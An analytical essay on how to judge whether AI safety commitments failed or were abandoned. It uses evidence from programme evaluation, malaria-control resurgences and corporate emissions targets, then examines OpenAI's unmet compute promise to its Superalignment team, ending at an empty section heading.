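# Judging Whether AI Safety Commitments Failed or Were Abandoned

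## What counts as a failed commitment and what counts as an abandoned one

An AI safety commitment is a public promise by a company or government to do something that lowers a risk from AI and to keep doing it. AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. More followed at international summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul, and twelve developers published standing policies on catastrophic risk after the 2024 Seoul summit. Some of these commitments still hold, but many have lapsed, as when a company skipped a test, closed a research team or rewrote a rule about when it would stop training.

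Observers disagree about why safety commitments lapse, and their explanations affect what people do next. If they conclude that a safeguard did not work when it never got a fair trial, nobody tries it again. Evaluators of health programmes call the false dismissal of a potentially effective programme a type III error. *How Has Intervention Fidelity Been Assessed in Smoking Cessation Interventions?*, a systematic review, notes that people may blame a programme's design for a disappointing result when the trouble lay in its delivery. Conversely, if people believe a poor safeguard was a good one that its backers abandoned, somebody revives it and wastes money and credibility on a measure that does not reduce the risk.

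People can also drop a safeguard because nothing bad has happened. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from safety engineering to AI, describes people relaxing a constraint before its value has had time to show, and treating a period without accidents as proof that they never needed it. The lack of accidents may have been luck, or the safeguard may have prevented them. Malaria, for example, has returned after cuts to control programmes, which suggests that the programmes had been holding it back.

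### The terms, with one invented example

A *safeguard* is a measure meant to reduce a risk, such as a test, a research team, a security control or a rule to pause. A *commitment* is a public promise to provide the safeguard and keep it in place. A company can keep its promise to the letter even if the promised test catches nothing. It can also break its promise and drop a test that works, though one can argue that such a promise has failed as a promise.

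Every safeguard has one or more *sponsors*, the executives, companies, governments or funders whose money, authority or attention keeps it going. A research team can get its budget from the company and its protection from one executive, and it can lose that protection while keeping the budget. Many company commitments are now part of a *frontier safety framework*, a published policy in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

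Suppose a company promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model for three weeks before release. Two years later, the arrangement has clearly achieved nothing. This could have happened in several different ways.

Perhaps the laboratory got its three weeks every time, but the models were still released with the dangerous abilities the tests were supposed to catch. That is a *design failure*, because the sponsor delivered the safeguard as promised but it did not reduce the risk.

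The laboratory might instead have tested only two of five releases, for four days each rather than twenty-one. That is a *delivery failure*, in which the sponsor never provides the safeguard at the promised strength. The *delivered share* is the fraction of the promised resources or activity that the sponsor provided, which here is 8 testing days out of 105, or just under 8 per cent. The laboratory never ran a three-week test, so nobody has learned whether one works.

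*Withdrawal* means removing support from a working or untested safeguard for reasons other than evidence that it did not work. For example, a new chief executive might cancel a testing contract to get a model to market before a rival, even though the tests were finding problems or had not run long enough for anyone to judge them. *Expiry* means that a commitment ends on a date set when it was made. If a company promised to test only models released up to the end of 2027, it would not break that promise by stopping in 2028, though people might still object to its decision not to renew.

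The company might also have published a new policy that replaced the outside laboratory with an internal team, and explained why. That would be an *open revision*, a public change with stated reasons. If the company instead released its next model untested, without announcing or explaining the change, that would be *quiet abandonment*.

Open revision and quiet abandonment describe how a commitment ended, while design failure, delivery failure and withdrawal describe what went wrong with the safeguard or its support. A single lapse therefore often needs two labels. For example, a company can withdraw support without saying so or explain the withdrawal in a long, candid blog post, and it may openly revise a commitment because it has excellent evidence that the old test was useless.

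A *competitor clause*, which lets a company relax its own safeguards if rivals do not have equivalent ones, makes it harder to classify a commitment as failed or abandoned. If the company in the example had included such a clause and used it to drop the test after a rival released an untested model, it would have kept its word, because the commitment itself allowed the withdrawal.

### Where design failure and delivery failure come from

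The distinction between a failed commitment and an abandoned one comes from the study of social programmes, where evaluators call the two theory failure and implementation failure. Carol Weiss (1997), in *Theory-Based Evaluation*, credits it to Edward Suchman's 1967 book *Evaluative Research*. Suchman separated programmes that never carried out their intended activities from programmes whose activities did not produce the desired effect. Chatterjee, Olsen and Holland (1976), in *Evaluation Research*, reproduce a diagram he drew a few years later, in which an activity is supposed to start a causal process that produces the effect. The programme has failed if the activity never starts the process, and the theory has failed if the process runs but the effect does not follow.

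An evaluator who measures only the final effect will see no effect whether a commitment failed or was abandoned. Huey-Tsyh Chen's *Method and Theory in Program Evaluation* (1990) discusses this "black box" evaluation, which compares a programme's inputs with its outcomes and ignores everything between. Chen points out that a finding of failure alone doesn't show whether the theory was wrong, the staff carried it out badly, the treatment was too weak or the measurement was too blunt to detect an effect.

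The remedy is to check the steps in between. *The Essence of Program Theory*, a textbook chapter, uses an imaginary scheme that gives each participant seven apples a week. If the participants end up no healthier, the apples may never have arrived, or people may not have eaten them. If people ate the apples but their vitamin C levels didn't rise, or rose without improving their health, the theory is wrong. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, Weiss similarly divides a job-training scheme into some fifteen small steps, any of which can fail, from young people hearing about the course to employers keeping them on.

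A promise of outside testing also depends on several steps. The tester must get the model that will be released, enough time with it, and methods capable of finding the dangerous ability. The finding must then reach someone with the power to delay the release, and that person must act on it. If the reports arrive and nobody reads them, a company that promised to act on the results has failed to deliver. If it promised only to commission tests, it has kept its promise, and the fault lies in the commitment's design, which didn't require it to use the results.

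Chatterjee and colleagues describe a programme that shows how outcomes alone can mislead. A Florida county set up a scheme to coordinate services for patients leaving state mental hospitals, and after two years researchers compared it with a similar county that had no coordinator. Only 36.3 per cent of patients in the coordinated county had their first contact with a community service within a month of discharge, compared with 81.3 per cent in the other county, and fewer received community services at all. More of them also returned to hospital, 46.9 per cent against 38.5 per cent, which would make coordination look harmful if readmissions were the only measure. But because the coordinated county was not getting patients into care promptly, its readmission rate is very weak evidence about whether prompt, joined-up care keeps people out of hospital.

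Chatterjee and colleagues were stricter, arguing that a programme's failure to set its causal process going gives grounds for doubting the theory as well as the execution. Their view has some merit. One company giving its testers four days is evidence about that company, but repeated delivery failures start to count against the design if every company that tries in good faith finds that no laboratory can do the work between finishing a model and releasing it.

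Unlike the apple scheme, many AI safeguards protect against events that have not happened, so there is often no final effect to measure and people can inspect only the intermediate steps.

### Why attention moves on

Suchman's diagram does not cover a programme that its sponsor stopped while it was working. The most useful starting point for such cases is an essay on environmental politics, *Up and Down with Ecology*, in which Anthony Downs (1972) argued that American public attention to domestic problems passes through a five-stage *issue-attention cycle*. In the first stage, only experts or interest groups worry about the problem. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public, which becomes euphoric about the prospect of solving the problem soon. In the third, people learn what a solution would cost, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit a great many of them.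 In the fourth, interest declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored, and by then a newer issue is usually alarming the public. In the fifth, the problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals. Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer from it directly, if its causes benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it had stopped being exciting. The risks of advanced AI fit at least the first two conditions fairly well.

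Downs relied on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, as the cycle predicts. But in the five areas where they could compare the periods before and after a peak, activity was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards, and the government more often replaced the bodies it had founded than left them alone. Downs had himself expected institutions created at the height of concern to outlast it, but a promise in a press release creates no such institution.

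The cycle describes the public's attention, and a sponsor's attention can shift at a different time. An executive may lose interest in a safeguard while voters are still alarmed. The promise may even help the alarm fade. *Why Do Issues Whose Time Has Come Stick Around*, a later study of political attention, observes that interest in an issue often collapses after policymakers respond superficially. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites similar research on AI, which found that early policy attention to safety was vulnerable to complacency after the first actions.

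### Five questions for every case

Political scientists who compare a small number of cases often ask the same questions about each, a method called structured, focused comparison. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies it to six arrangements for governing AI. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgement, but a reader who disagrees can point to the particular answer that seems wrong. Lapsed commitments can be assessed in the same way, using five questions.

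A promise must be specific for anyone to check whether it was kept. Nobody can show that a company has stopped "supporting external testing" if it never specified how much, by whom or when. Specific instructions also seem to get better results. *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* (Carroll, Patterson and colleagues, 2007) cites a study in which family doctors were, by their own report, almost twice as likely to follow clear and detailed recommendations as vague ones. Vagueness was a problem in the White House commitments, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Companies can also make a commitment vaguer later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found one framework that used "would" for its commitments in February and "may" throughout by August.

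The delivered share is how much of a commitment was carried out. Carroll and colleagues measure delivery by content (whether the right thing was done), frequency, duration and coverage (whether it reached everyone it was meant to reach). Delivery often falls short even when nobody has lost interest. In one residential treatment programme for adolescents that they cite, staff spent only about half the required time on the prescribed activities. A low delivered share all but rules out concluding that the design failed, because the design was never properly tested. Even a high share does not prove that the design failed, because the missing part may have been essential. For example, a company might give outside testers everything it promised except the final model, and the rest may be of no use to them without it.

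*Did any evidence show the safeguard not working?* The evidence has to concern the safeguard itself, such as a dangerous ability that the tests missed, and it has to predate the lapse. A quiet year does not count, for the reason already given. If several companies ran the same safeguard at different strengths and the stronger versions caught no more than the weaker ones, that would be evidence against the design. This comparison applies a recommendation from Rogers (2007), who looked back on Weiss's chapter after ten years and suggested using differences in how fully people implement a programme to test the theory behind it.

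Events just before a lapse can help show whether a commitment failed or was abandoned. A damning test result points towards design failure. A change of leadership, a budget cut or a rival's launch points towards withdrawal. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* lists new leadership, political pressure and the search for competitive advantage among the reasons why people relax safeguards early. Timing alone is weak evidence, because rivals release models every few weeks and almost any lapse will follow some recent change. The case for withdrawal also needs evidence linking the change to the lapse, such as a reassigned budget or a statement from the decision-maker.

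*Was the lapse announced, and with what reasons?* Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of frontier safety frameworks with the companies' own accounts of what they had changed. Across eight revisions that came with an account, Zhu counted 392 material changes to commitments. For 30 per cent of them, the account did not mention even the general class of commitment affected. Including changes where the account named the class but not what had happened to it raises the figure to 64 per cent. On that broader count, 70 per cent of weakened commitments went unreported, against 52 per cent of strengthened ones. Language models did much of the coding using Zhu's codebook, and no second person checked it. The 30 per cent figure is more reliable than the 64 per cent figure, because the models used as a check agreed far better on whether an account mentioned a change at all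 than on whether it described the change properly.

When a company changes a commitment without saying so, its silence does not prove a motive. The people who write a changelog may describe the main themes of a revision and miss changes to individual promises, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that a company may weaken its public text while its internal practice stays the same or improves. The reasons a company gives can also mislead. Zhu found that Google DeepMind had removed a numerical anchor, a doubling relative to the 2020–2024 pace, from one of its thresholds, while its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a justification within thirty days of any material change to a framework, and the European Union's code of practice asks for a changelog explaining how and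 why the text changed, but neither requires a company to list each commitment it altered.

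## How malaria control and corporate climate targets have been judged

Researchers in malaria control and climate policy have collected large numbers of lapsed programmes and promises and tried to work out what became of them. Malaria researchers asked whether the disease had come back to places that had nearly got rid of it because the insecticides and drugs had stopped working or because people had stopped using them. Climate researchers followed companies' promises to cut emissions up to the promised date and checked how many the companies had kept, missed or stopped mentioning.

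### Seventy-five returns of malaria

Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Malaria resurgence*, searched the literature for every documented case in which malaria rose again after control measures had reduced it. They counted only rises that lasted longer than a single year or transmission season, and found 75 in 61 countries, from the 1930s to the 2000s.

They assume that every area has a natural level of malaria, which depends on its mosquitoes, its environment and how people live. Spraying houses with insecticide pushes the disease below that level but usually leaves the level unchanged, so malaria rises again once spraying stops. Economic development can lower the natural level permanently, but slowly.

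Two reviewers independently sorted every suggested cause of each resurgence into three groups, then settled their disagreements. They also recorded whether the source had only asserted the cause or backed it with in-depth analysis.

| Suggested cause | What it includes | Resurgences (of 75) | Causes with in-depth support (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened control programme | Funding shortages, deliberate halts, complacency, poor execution, war | 68 | 27 |
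| Greater potential for transmission | Migration, dams and irrigation, weather, poverty, war | 44 | 15 |
| Technical problems | Mosquitoes resistant to insecticides, parasites resistant to drugs | 24 | 3 |

The groups overlap, which is why the resurgences in the table add up to 136. A resurgence appears in two rows if, for example, donors left the country while its mosquitoes were becoming resistant to DDT, and the counts don't show which cause mattered more.

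Most of these claims also had thin support, since only 45 of the 273 suggested causes in the literature came with in-depth analysis. Weakened programmes were still the most common cause among those 45, so the main finding holds, but on much less evidence. Cohen and colleagues add that people who work for a national malaria programme may be reluctant to blame it, which would make weak programmes look less common than they were. The bias could also run the other way, because several of the reviewers worked for the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which receives money to help governments maintain their gains against malaria.

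The 68 cases include more than withdrawals. Funding shortages figured in 37 resurgences (39 in the paper's abstract), complacency or poor execution in 32, deliberate halts in 17, and war or disaster in 17, with some resurgences counted under more than one cause. A programme that had enough money but did the work badly was a delivery failure. Mauritius, for example, stopped regular testing and cut back its mosquito control after it was certified malaria-free. Many of the deliberate halts were pilot projects that were always meant to be temporary, so "expiry" describes them better. War fits none of the labels well, since it can stop a programme that everybody still supports.

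Resistance is the closest thing in the table to design failure, but it is hard to separate from a shortage of funds. DDT was among the cheapest insecticides, so a country whose mosquitoes had become resistant to it needed to buy a more expensive one. Nicaragua faced both resistance and a shortage of funds in 1960, and malaria returned to its original level. Indonesia had resistance to both insecticides and drugs, yet it greatly reduced malaria once it stepped up its control measures again. This suggests that resistance made control harder and more expensive but not useless.

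### India, Thailand and Zanzibar

At the end of the 1950s, the US aid agency USAID supplied India with DDT for a campaign to eradicate malaria. Cases in India fell from an estimated 100 million a year in the early twentieth century to about 100,000 in 1965. Then the American commitment ended. India could not buy or make enough insecticide, and in 1965–66 its supply fell more than 30 per cent short of what it needed. By 1976 India had 6 million cases a year.

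Cohen and colleagues think the lack of DDT was probably a key cause. If so, India's programme suffered a delivery failure because a sponsor had left. They say only that the American commitment had ended, which could mean that it expired. But *Prevention of re-establishment of malaria*, a later review, says USAID withdrew because cases had fallen and it expected India to pay.

*A historical perspective of malaria policy and control in India* offers a rival explanation. It attributes the 1976 peak, which it puts at 6.47 million cases, to growing insecticide resistance, rapid urbanisation and migration, as well as administrative and financial trouble. It also says the original plan covered only rural areas, while outbreaks in the towns became more frequent as the towns grew. That omission was a design fault that more DDT would not have corrected. On resistance, Cohen and colleagues argue that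 DDT still partly worked and that India could have used other insecticides. The shortfall came at the start of the rise, so it probably explains the early years better than the peak a decade later.

Thailand is a clearer case of withdrawal. Foreign donors phased out their support in 1970, after the share of blood samples containing malaria parasites had fallen to 1.7 per cent. Within six years the share had risen to 8.0 per cent. Cohen and colleagues list Thailand among the countries where donors appear to have moved their money elsewhere because the programme had succeeded. They see this as part of a general pattern in which success makes the disease less visible and the budget easier to cut. Thai health workers also had trouble finding cases among people who travelled in and out of infected areas, so the loss of funding may not explain the whole rise. But the tools evidently still worked,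 since *Relegating malaria resurgences to history* (Newman 2012), a commentary on the review, counts Thailand among the countries that have greatly reduced malaria since the early 1990s by intensifying prevention and keeping it up.

USAID paid for a malaria control project in Zanzibar in the 1980s. The project was closed with about $1 million unspent because its sponsors thought it had failed. On Pemba, one of the two main islands, 23.2 per cent of people tested had malaria in 1989. By 1994 the figure was over 60 per cent. Closing an ineffective project should have made little difference, so the rise suggests that this one had been holding malaria down, though perhaps by less than its sponsors wanted. The comparison is rough because the 1994 figure comes from a survey of schoolchildren, who often have higher infection rates than the population as a whole.

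From 1957 to 1968 the World Health Organization (WHO) ran a campaign to eliminate malaria in Zanzibar, mainly by spraying houses. *Rebounding Malaria and the failures of eradication in Zanzibar* (Graboyes and Meta, 2022) reconstructs the campaign from archives and interviews. The campaign was a great success at controlling malaria, cutting the infection rate to below 5 per cent, but it failed to eliminate the disease as the WHO had promised. A WHO assessment in 1963 described the project as "a considerable embarrassment". Whether the programme counts as a success therefore depends on which goal it is judged against. Even the failure to eliminate malaria is weak evidence about the programme's design, because the sprayers never managed to treat every building twice a year, as the plan required.

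People still disagree about why that campaign ended. Cohen and colleagues report that Zanzibar's leader, Sheikh Karume, suspended the spraying because he believed Africans were "malaria-proof". A retired doctor told Graboyes and Meta that the revolutionary government had thrown the WHO out on suspicion of spying. The effects are better documented, although local records from the period no longer exist. By 1973 the infection rate on the main island was back to 54 per cent, and in 1983 it reached 78 per cent, higher than the 52 to 69 per cent of the years before the campaign. Graboyes and Meta attribute the higher rate to lost immunity, an example of how withdrawing a safeguard can leave people worse off than if they had never had it. People who catch malaria repeatedly build up some protection, and a decade with little malaria had taken it away.

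### Withdrawal as a natural experiment

Stopping a programme also tests whether it was working. Social scientists call this a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changes one condition and lets them observe the effect. If malaria rises after spraying stops and falls after it resumes, the spraying was probably working.

The strength of this test depends on why the programme stopped. A war stops spraying but also drives people into infected areas, so nobody can tell which of the two brought malaria back. A pilot project that ends on schedule gives cleaner evidence because its end date doesn't depend on local conditions. A pilot in Garki, Nigeria, cut the infection rate to below 5 per cent, and after it ended the rate quickly returned to its old level of around 50 per cent.

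The best-measured recent case is Bioko, an island of about 270,000 people in Equatorial Guinea where a malaria project has sprayed houses since 2004. In January 2024, negotiations over its funding ran late. The project stopped spraying houses and treating mosquito breeding sites, and closed the points where people collected bed nets, even where it had supplies in stock. Clinics kept diagnosing and treating patients. The funders reached an agreement in July, and spraying resumed in late September.

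Galick, Hergott and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a one-year interruption to vector control on Bioko Island*, measured the effect with an interrupted time series. This method projects the trend from before an interruption forward and compares it with what happened. They had two sets of data:

- Public clinics confirmed 15,121 cases in 2024, 41 per cent more than the average for the previous three years. After allowing for rainfall and existing trends, the researchers estimated that uninterrupted control could have prevented 23.1 per cent of the 2024 cases, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 9.2 to 33.7.
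- An annual household survey, which tested about 13,000 people in 2024, found that 15.9 per cent had malaria, up from 12.9 per cent in 2023. The odds of infection were 20 per cent higher than the earlier trend predicted, with an interval of 7 to 35.

Cases fell sharply once spraying resumed, and by the end of the year they were close to the level the researchers would have expected without any interruption. The same thing happened on a larger scale in Uganda. Malaria rose quickly when spraying stopped, and *Resurgent and delayed malaria* notes that control worked again after spraying restarted.

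The Bioko study has weaknesses. It had no comparison island, and a new public hospital opened in the month the interruption began, which could have increased the number of cases doctors found. Galick and colleagues reply that cases at that hospital also fell after spraying resumed. The household survey, which does not depend on who goes to hospital, also showed a rise. But the effect was statistically clear only in the district containing the capital, and in two of the other three districts the infection rate was slightly lower than the main model predicted. The project's sponsors paid for the study, and staff of the organisation that runs the project helped write it.

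A preprint by Galick, Hergott and colleagues (2025) put the preventable share of cases at 25.3 per cent, close to the final figure. But the estimate of the further increase prevented by the return of spraying rose from 7.0 per cent in the preprint to 13.3 per cent in the final version, with a much wider interval. The direction of the effect is fairly certain, but its size depends a good deal on the model. Malaria on the island has since fallen further. ATTA's *Equatorial Guinea Launches $116 Million National Malaria Elimination Strategy* (2026) gives an infection rate of 7.2 per cent for 2025, although this may not have been measured in the same way as the survey's 15.9 per cent.

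Another such test may be under way in northern Zambia. CIDRAP News' *‘We are worried’* reports that hospital admissions for malaria are rising there after cuts in American funding. One interviewee thought the lack of spraying was the likely cause.

A collection of resurgences cannot show how often malaria returns after control stops, because it leaves out places where malaria did not return. Yukich and Chitnis (2017), in *Modelling the implications of stopping vector control for malaria control and elimination*, make this criticism of Cohen's review. They looked for counterexamples and found only one published controlled study in which a programme stopped before eliminating malaria and no resurgence followed. That study took place in an area with little malaria, and even there infection gradually returned to the level of an unsprayed area over nearly ten years. Stopping was dangerous mainly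 where malaria was still circulating, since Cohen and colleagues found later resurgences in only four of the 50 successful elimination programmes on a list they cite.

Programmes can also stop too early by following their own rules. The global eradication campaign of the 1950s and 1960s told countries to end general spraying once infections fell below a set threshold. Sri Lanka's cases fell from 2.8 million in 1946 to 17 in 1963. The country stopped spraying the next year, in line with the guidance, and had 538,000 cases in 1969. Weak surveillance and the movement of people to mining and farming areas made the resurgence worse, but the initial fault lay in the stopping rule, not lost interest or a broken promise. The campaign later lowered its threshold from 5 infections per 10,000 people a year to 1 because malaria had returned in too many places under the higher one.

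### Emissions targets that disappeared

Malaria researchers could usually find out that a programme had stopped. But a company's climate target may disappear from its reports, and a researcher who counts only admitted failures will miss it. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2023), in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, therefore counted vanished targets separately. They used the annual questionnaires in which companies tell CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, whether they have an emissions target, when it ends and how far along it is.

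They found 1,041 firms with targets ending in 2020. To focus on serious promises, they kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered over 80 per cent of the relevant emissions. They counted a target as achieved if the firm's last report on it showed it completed. They counted an unfinished target as failed if the firm was still reporting on it in 2021, and as *disappeared* if the firm's last report on it came before 2021. They left out firms that had stopped answering CDP altogether, since a merger or another business event could explain that.

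On these definitions, 633 firms achieved their targets, 88 failed and 320 had targets that disappeared. The abstract of the published article (Lu 2025) gives the same counts of failures and disappearances. Of all 1,041 firms, 61 per cent are known to have succeeded, but the share rises to 88 per cent if the disappearances are left out and only the 721 firms that reported an outcome are counted. The count of 320 excludes firms that achieved one target and silently dropped another, because they are counted as successes.

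Firms whose targets disappeared did not necessarily miss them. These firms were more likely than successful firms to have fallen behind schedule in earlier years, but their emissions cuts were similar. The pandemic does not explain most of the disappearances, since only 15 per cent of them happened in 2020.

The category covers quite different cases. Hyundai Motor told CDP in 2018 that it had moved its target year to 2030 and 2050 to match government targets and the Paris Agreement, which was an open revision. Finnair had promised to improve its emissions intensity by 17 per cent between 2013 and 2020, but by 2019 it was only 54 per cent of the way there. It admitted in that year's sustainability report that it would probably miss the target, then did not report the outcome. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that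 by 2020 the airline had two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. Finnair's case falls between open revision and quiet abandonment. Counting disappearances can identify which firms to look at, but researchers must still read the documents to find out what happened.

Jiang and colleagues found press coverage of the failure for only three of the 88 firms that missed their targets, and all three had acknowledged the shortfall themselves. They found no coverage of the targets that had disappeared. Of the 78 sustainability reports they obtained from firms that missed their targets, only 26 acknowledged the shortfall, 16 of them in plain words.

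CDP released the results to investors on 11 October 2021, but neither the share prices nor the trading volumes of firms that had missed their targets moved significantly. Compared with firms that had met their targets, these firms also saw no significant changes in environmental shareholder proposals, the tone of their environmental press coverage or their overall environmental ratings. However, firms that had missed relatively easy targets lost about 5 per cent on one agency's environmental score.

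This silence may have protected them. When headlines said that Kraft Heinz and FedEx would miss their 2020 goals, their shares did 5.8 and 4.2 per cent worse than expected over the twelve days around the news. Both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two companies are far too few to establish that publicity was the reason, especially during a pandemic.

Announcing a target did bring firms some credit. Of the 1,041 firms, 194 had announced new targets in press releases or news coverage, and the researchers found 218 news articles about them. After firms first reported their 2020 targets, their long-term environmental media scores rose by 1.3 per cent and their scores from two rating agencies rose by 2.1 and 3.9 per cent. The gains were small, and share prices did not respond, but a company could get them without ever reporting whether it had met its target.

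NewClimate Institute, a research group that assesses companies' climate plans, made the same complaint in 2025, arguing that the system still rewarded ambition over action and did little to check whether companies delivered. Finnair's replacement target has since reached its deadline, and many more companies have targets that end in 2030.

### What carries over to AI companies

The malaria evidence depends on counting cases every year and knowing the level to which they return when control stops. Most AI commitments have no equivalent of either. Clinics on Bioko could count the extra cases within months of the last spraying, but AI safeguards are meant to prevent catastrophes that have not happened, so there is nothing to count. The level of risk without the safeguard also keeps changing, because each new model can do things that the last one could not.

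A company could still learn something from withdrawal by measuring an earlier step. If it plans to replace an outside testing laboratory with an internal team, it could have both test the same models for a few releases and count the dangerous abilities each missed. The company would then know whether the change would make the tests worse before it ended the old arrangement, though not whether the tests prevent disasters.

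Researchers linked 44 malaria resurgences to greater potential for transmission. In Brazil, nearly a million people moved into the Amazon during the 1970s, and a malaria programme that had coped with a smaller population faced a much harder job. An AI safeguard can become inadequate in much the same way when models improve. A three-week test may be long enough for one model and far too short for a more capable one. Strictly, this is a design failure, but it calls for a longer test, whereas a test that never found anything useful may need replacing.

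Evaluators can also easily apply Cohen's practice of grading the evidence to AI commitments. Commentators on a lapsed commitment often name a cause without showing how they know, as happened with 228 of the 273 causes suggested in the malaria literature. Recording which explanations are supported by documents or data takes little effort and helps readers avoid mistaking a frequently repeated guess for a finding.

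Counting commitments that have disappeared takes more preparation. Jiang and colleagues could do it because each target had a number and an end date, and CDP asked every firm the same questions each year. AI companies have no equivalent questionnaire, and many of their promises have no deadline. A researcher would first need to list every promise as originally worded, then look for each one in later documents. Zhu's comparison of successive safety frameworks does part of this, but it covers only what companies wrote, and a promise can stay in a document long after the company has stopped acting on it.

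There are only about a dozen major AI developers, too few for the kind of statistical comparison that was possible with 1,041 firms. But journalists watch the leading AI companies far more closely than they watch a typical manufacturer's emissions, so a lapse may be harder to hide. AI companies may therefore be less likely to get credit for announcing a commitment while the result goes unmentioned, though no comparable study has tested this.

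Outsiders will often find the delivered share harder to measure at AI companies. India's insecticide shortage was visible because one government had stopped supplying DDT and another could not replace it. An AI company usually pays for its own safeguards, carries them out and keeps the records, so it can cut a safety team's resources without outsiders knowing how much the team had before.

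## OpenAI's Superalignment team and its promised computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set up a research team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years, and hoped to solve it in that time. "Compute" means the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

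Like the climate targets that Jiang and colleagues followed, the promise had a number and an end date, so it should have been easier to check than most AI safety commitments. But OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, and the company and the team's former members still give different accounts of what happened to the 20 per cent.

### What 20 per cent meant

Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team for the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. One of them said OpenAI had never made clear how it would calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year adding up to 20, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing until July 2026 without breaking its promise.

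It was also unclear what the 20 per cent was a share of. OpenAI referred to the compute it had secured by July 2023, but on the day of the announcement SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the team would get 20 per cent of the infrastructure available to OpenAI over the next four years. That would be a much bigger promise, because OpenAI keeps adding chips. The word "secured" is also ambiguous, since it could include chips that OpenAI had reserved but couldn't use yet. The announcement gave no total in chips or dollars, so outsiders couldn't calculate how much compute the team was due.

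OpenAI also did not promise all of the compute to the new team. It called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected "many teams to contribute", so compute that another team used for work on controlling superintelligent AI could count towards the total.

The promise became broader a year later. In July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking whether the company would honour it and, if not, what percentage it was giving to safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise of 20 per cent for safety-related research over multiple years, NDTV reported. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, Altman said the commitment covered "safety efforts across the entire company".

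Altman presented this as what OpenAI had said the previous July, but the original promise was for superintelligence alignment. The 2023 announcement said Superalignment would add to OpenAI's existing work on making products such as ChatGPT safe. Under the newer wording, that existing work could count towards the 20 per cent, so OpenAI might meet the target without devoting any more computing power to superintelligence alignment.

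### How the team lost its case for more chips

According to Kahn's sources, Superalignment got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reassess every quarter, rather than from a fifth of the company's chips set aside for the team. Researchers who needed more between budgets could ask for "flex" compute, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. All of Kahn's sources said the team never got close to 20 per cent.

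The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. People close to a research team also have some reason to blame its troubles on a lack of resources. But Leike said much the same as the sources under his own name when he resigned, and OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

The team also lost Sutskever, its most powerful supporter. In November 2023 he voted, as a member of OpenAI's board, to fire Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board. He remained an employee until May 2024 but never came back to work, and Kahn's sources said he had no part in directing the team after that November. The sources thought he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute.

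OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and would move them to other jobs in the company.

### The delivered share

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that included an estimate of how much computing power the team received, which was less than promised. Tech Brew's summary says the team got only around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes more of the passage. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it gave the estimate, as a share of "the company's compute". A researcher on the team added that most of its chips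 were in the oldest and worst cluster. The team's researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

If OpenAI owed the team 20 per cent and gave it 1 to 2 per cent, it delivered 5 to 10 per cent of what it owed. The other readings of the promise give very different results.

| Reading of the promise | Due in the first year | Delivered share, if the team got 1–2 per cent |
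|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent in every year | 20 per cent | 5–10 per cent |
| 5 per cent in every year | 5 per cent | 20–40 per cent |
| 1 or 2 per cent for three years, then the rest | 1–2 per cent | Roughly on schedule |

These figures assume that both percentages are shares of the same total, which may be wrong. The promise was about compute secured by July 2023, while the four people may have meant all the compute OpenAI had when they worked there. If the total had doubled by then, the team's 1 to 2 per cent would equal 2 to 4 per cent of the July 2023 amount, and the delivered share in the first row would double to 10 to 20 per cent. If "secured" included capacity that OpenAI couldn't use yet, the delivered share would be lower than shown. The figures also leave out any compute that other teams used on the same problem.

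Under the schedule in the last row of the table, OpenAI would not have underdelivered during the team's lifetime, but it would have had to provide 14 to 17 per cent in the fourth year. There is little sign that anyone planned this. According to the New Yorker passage that Mowshowitz quotes, when Leike complained to Murati about the shortage, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she had expected OpenAI to provide a large final instalment, she could have told him so.

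### What the team found

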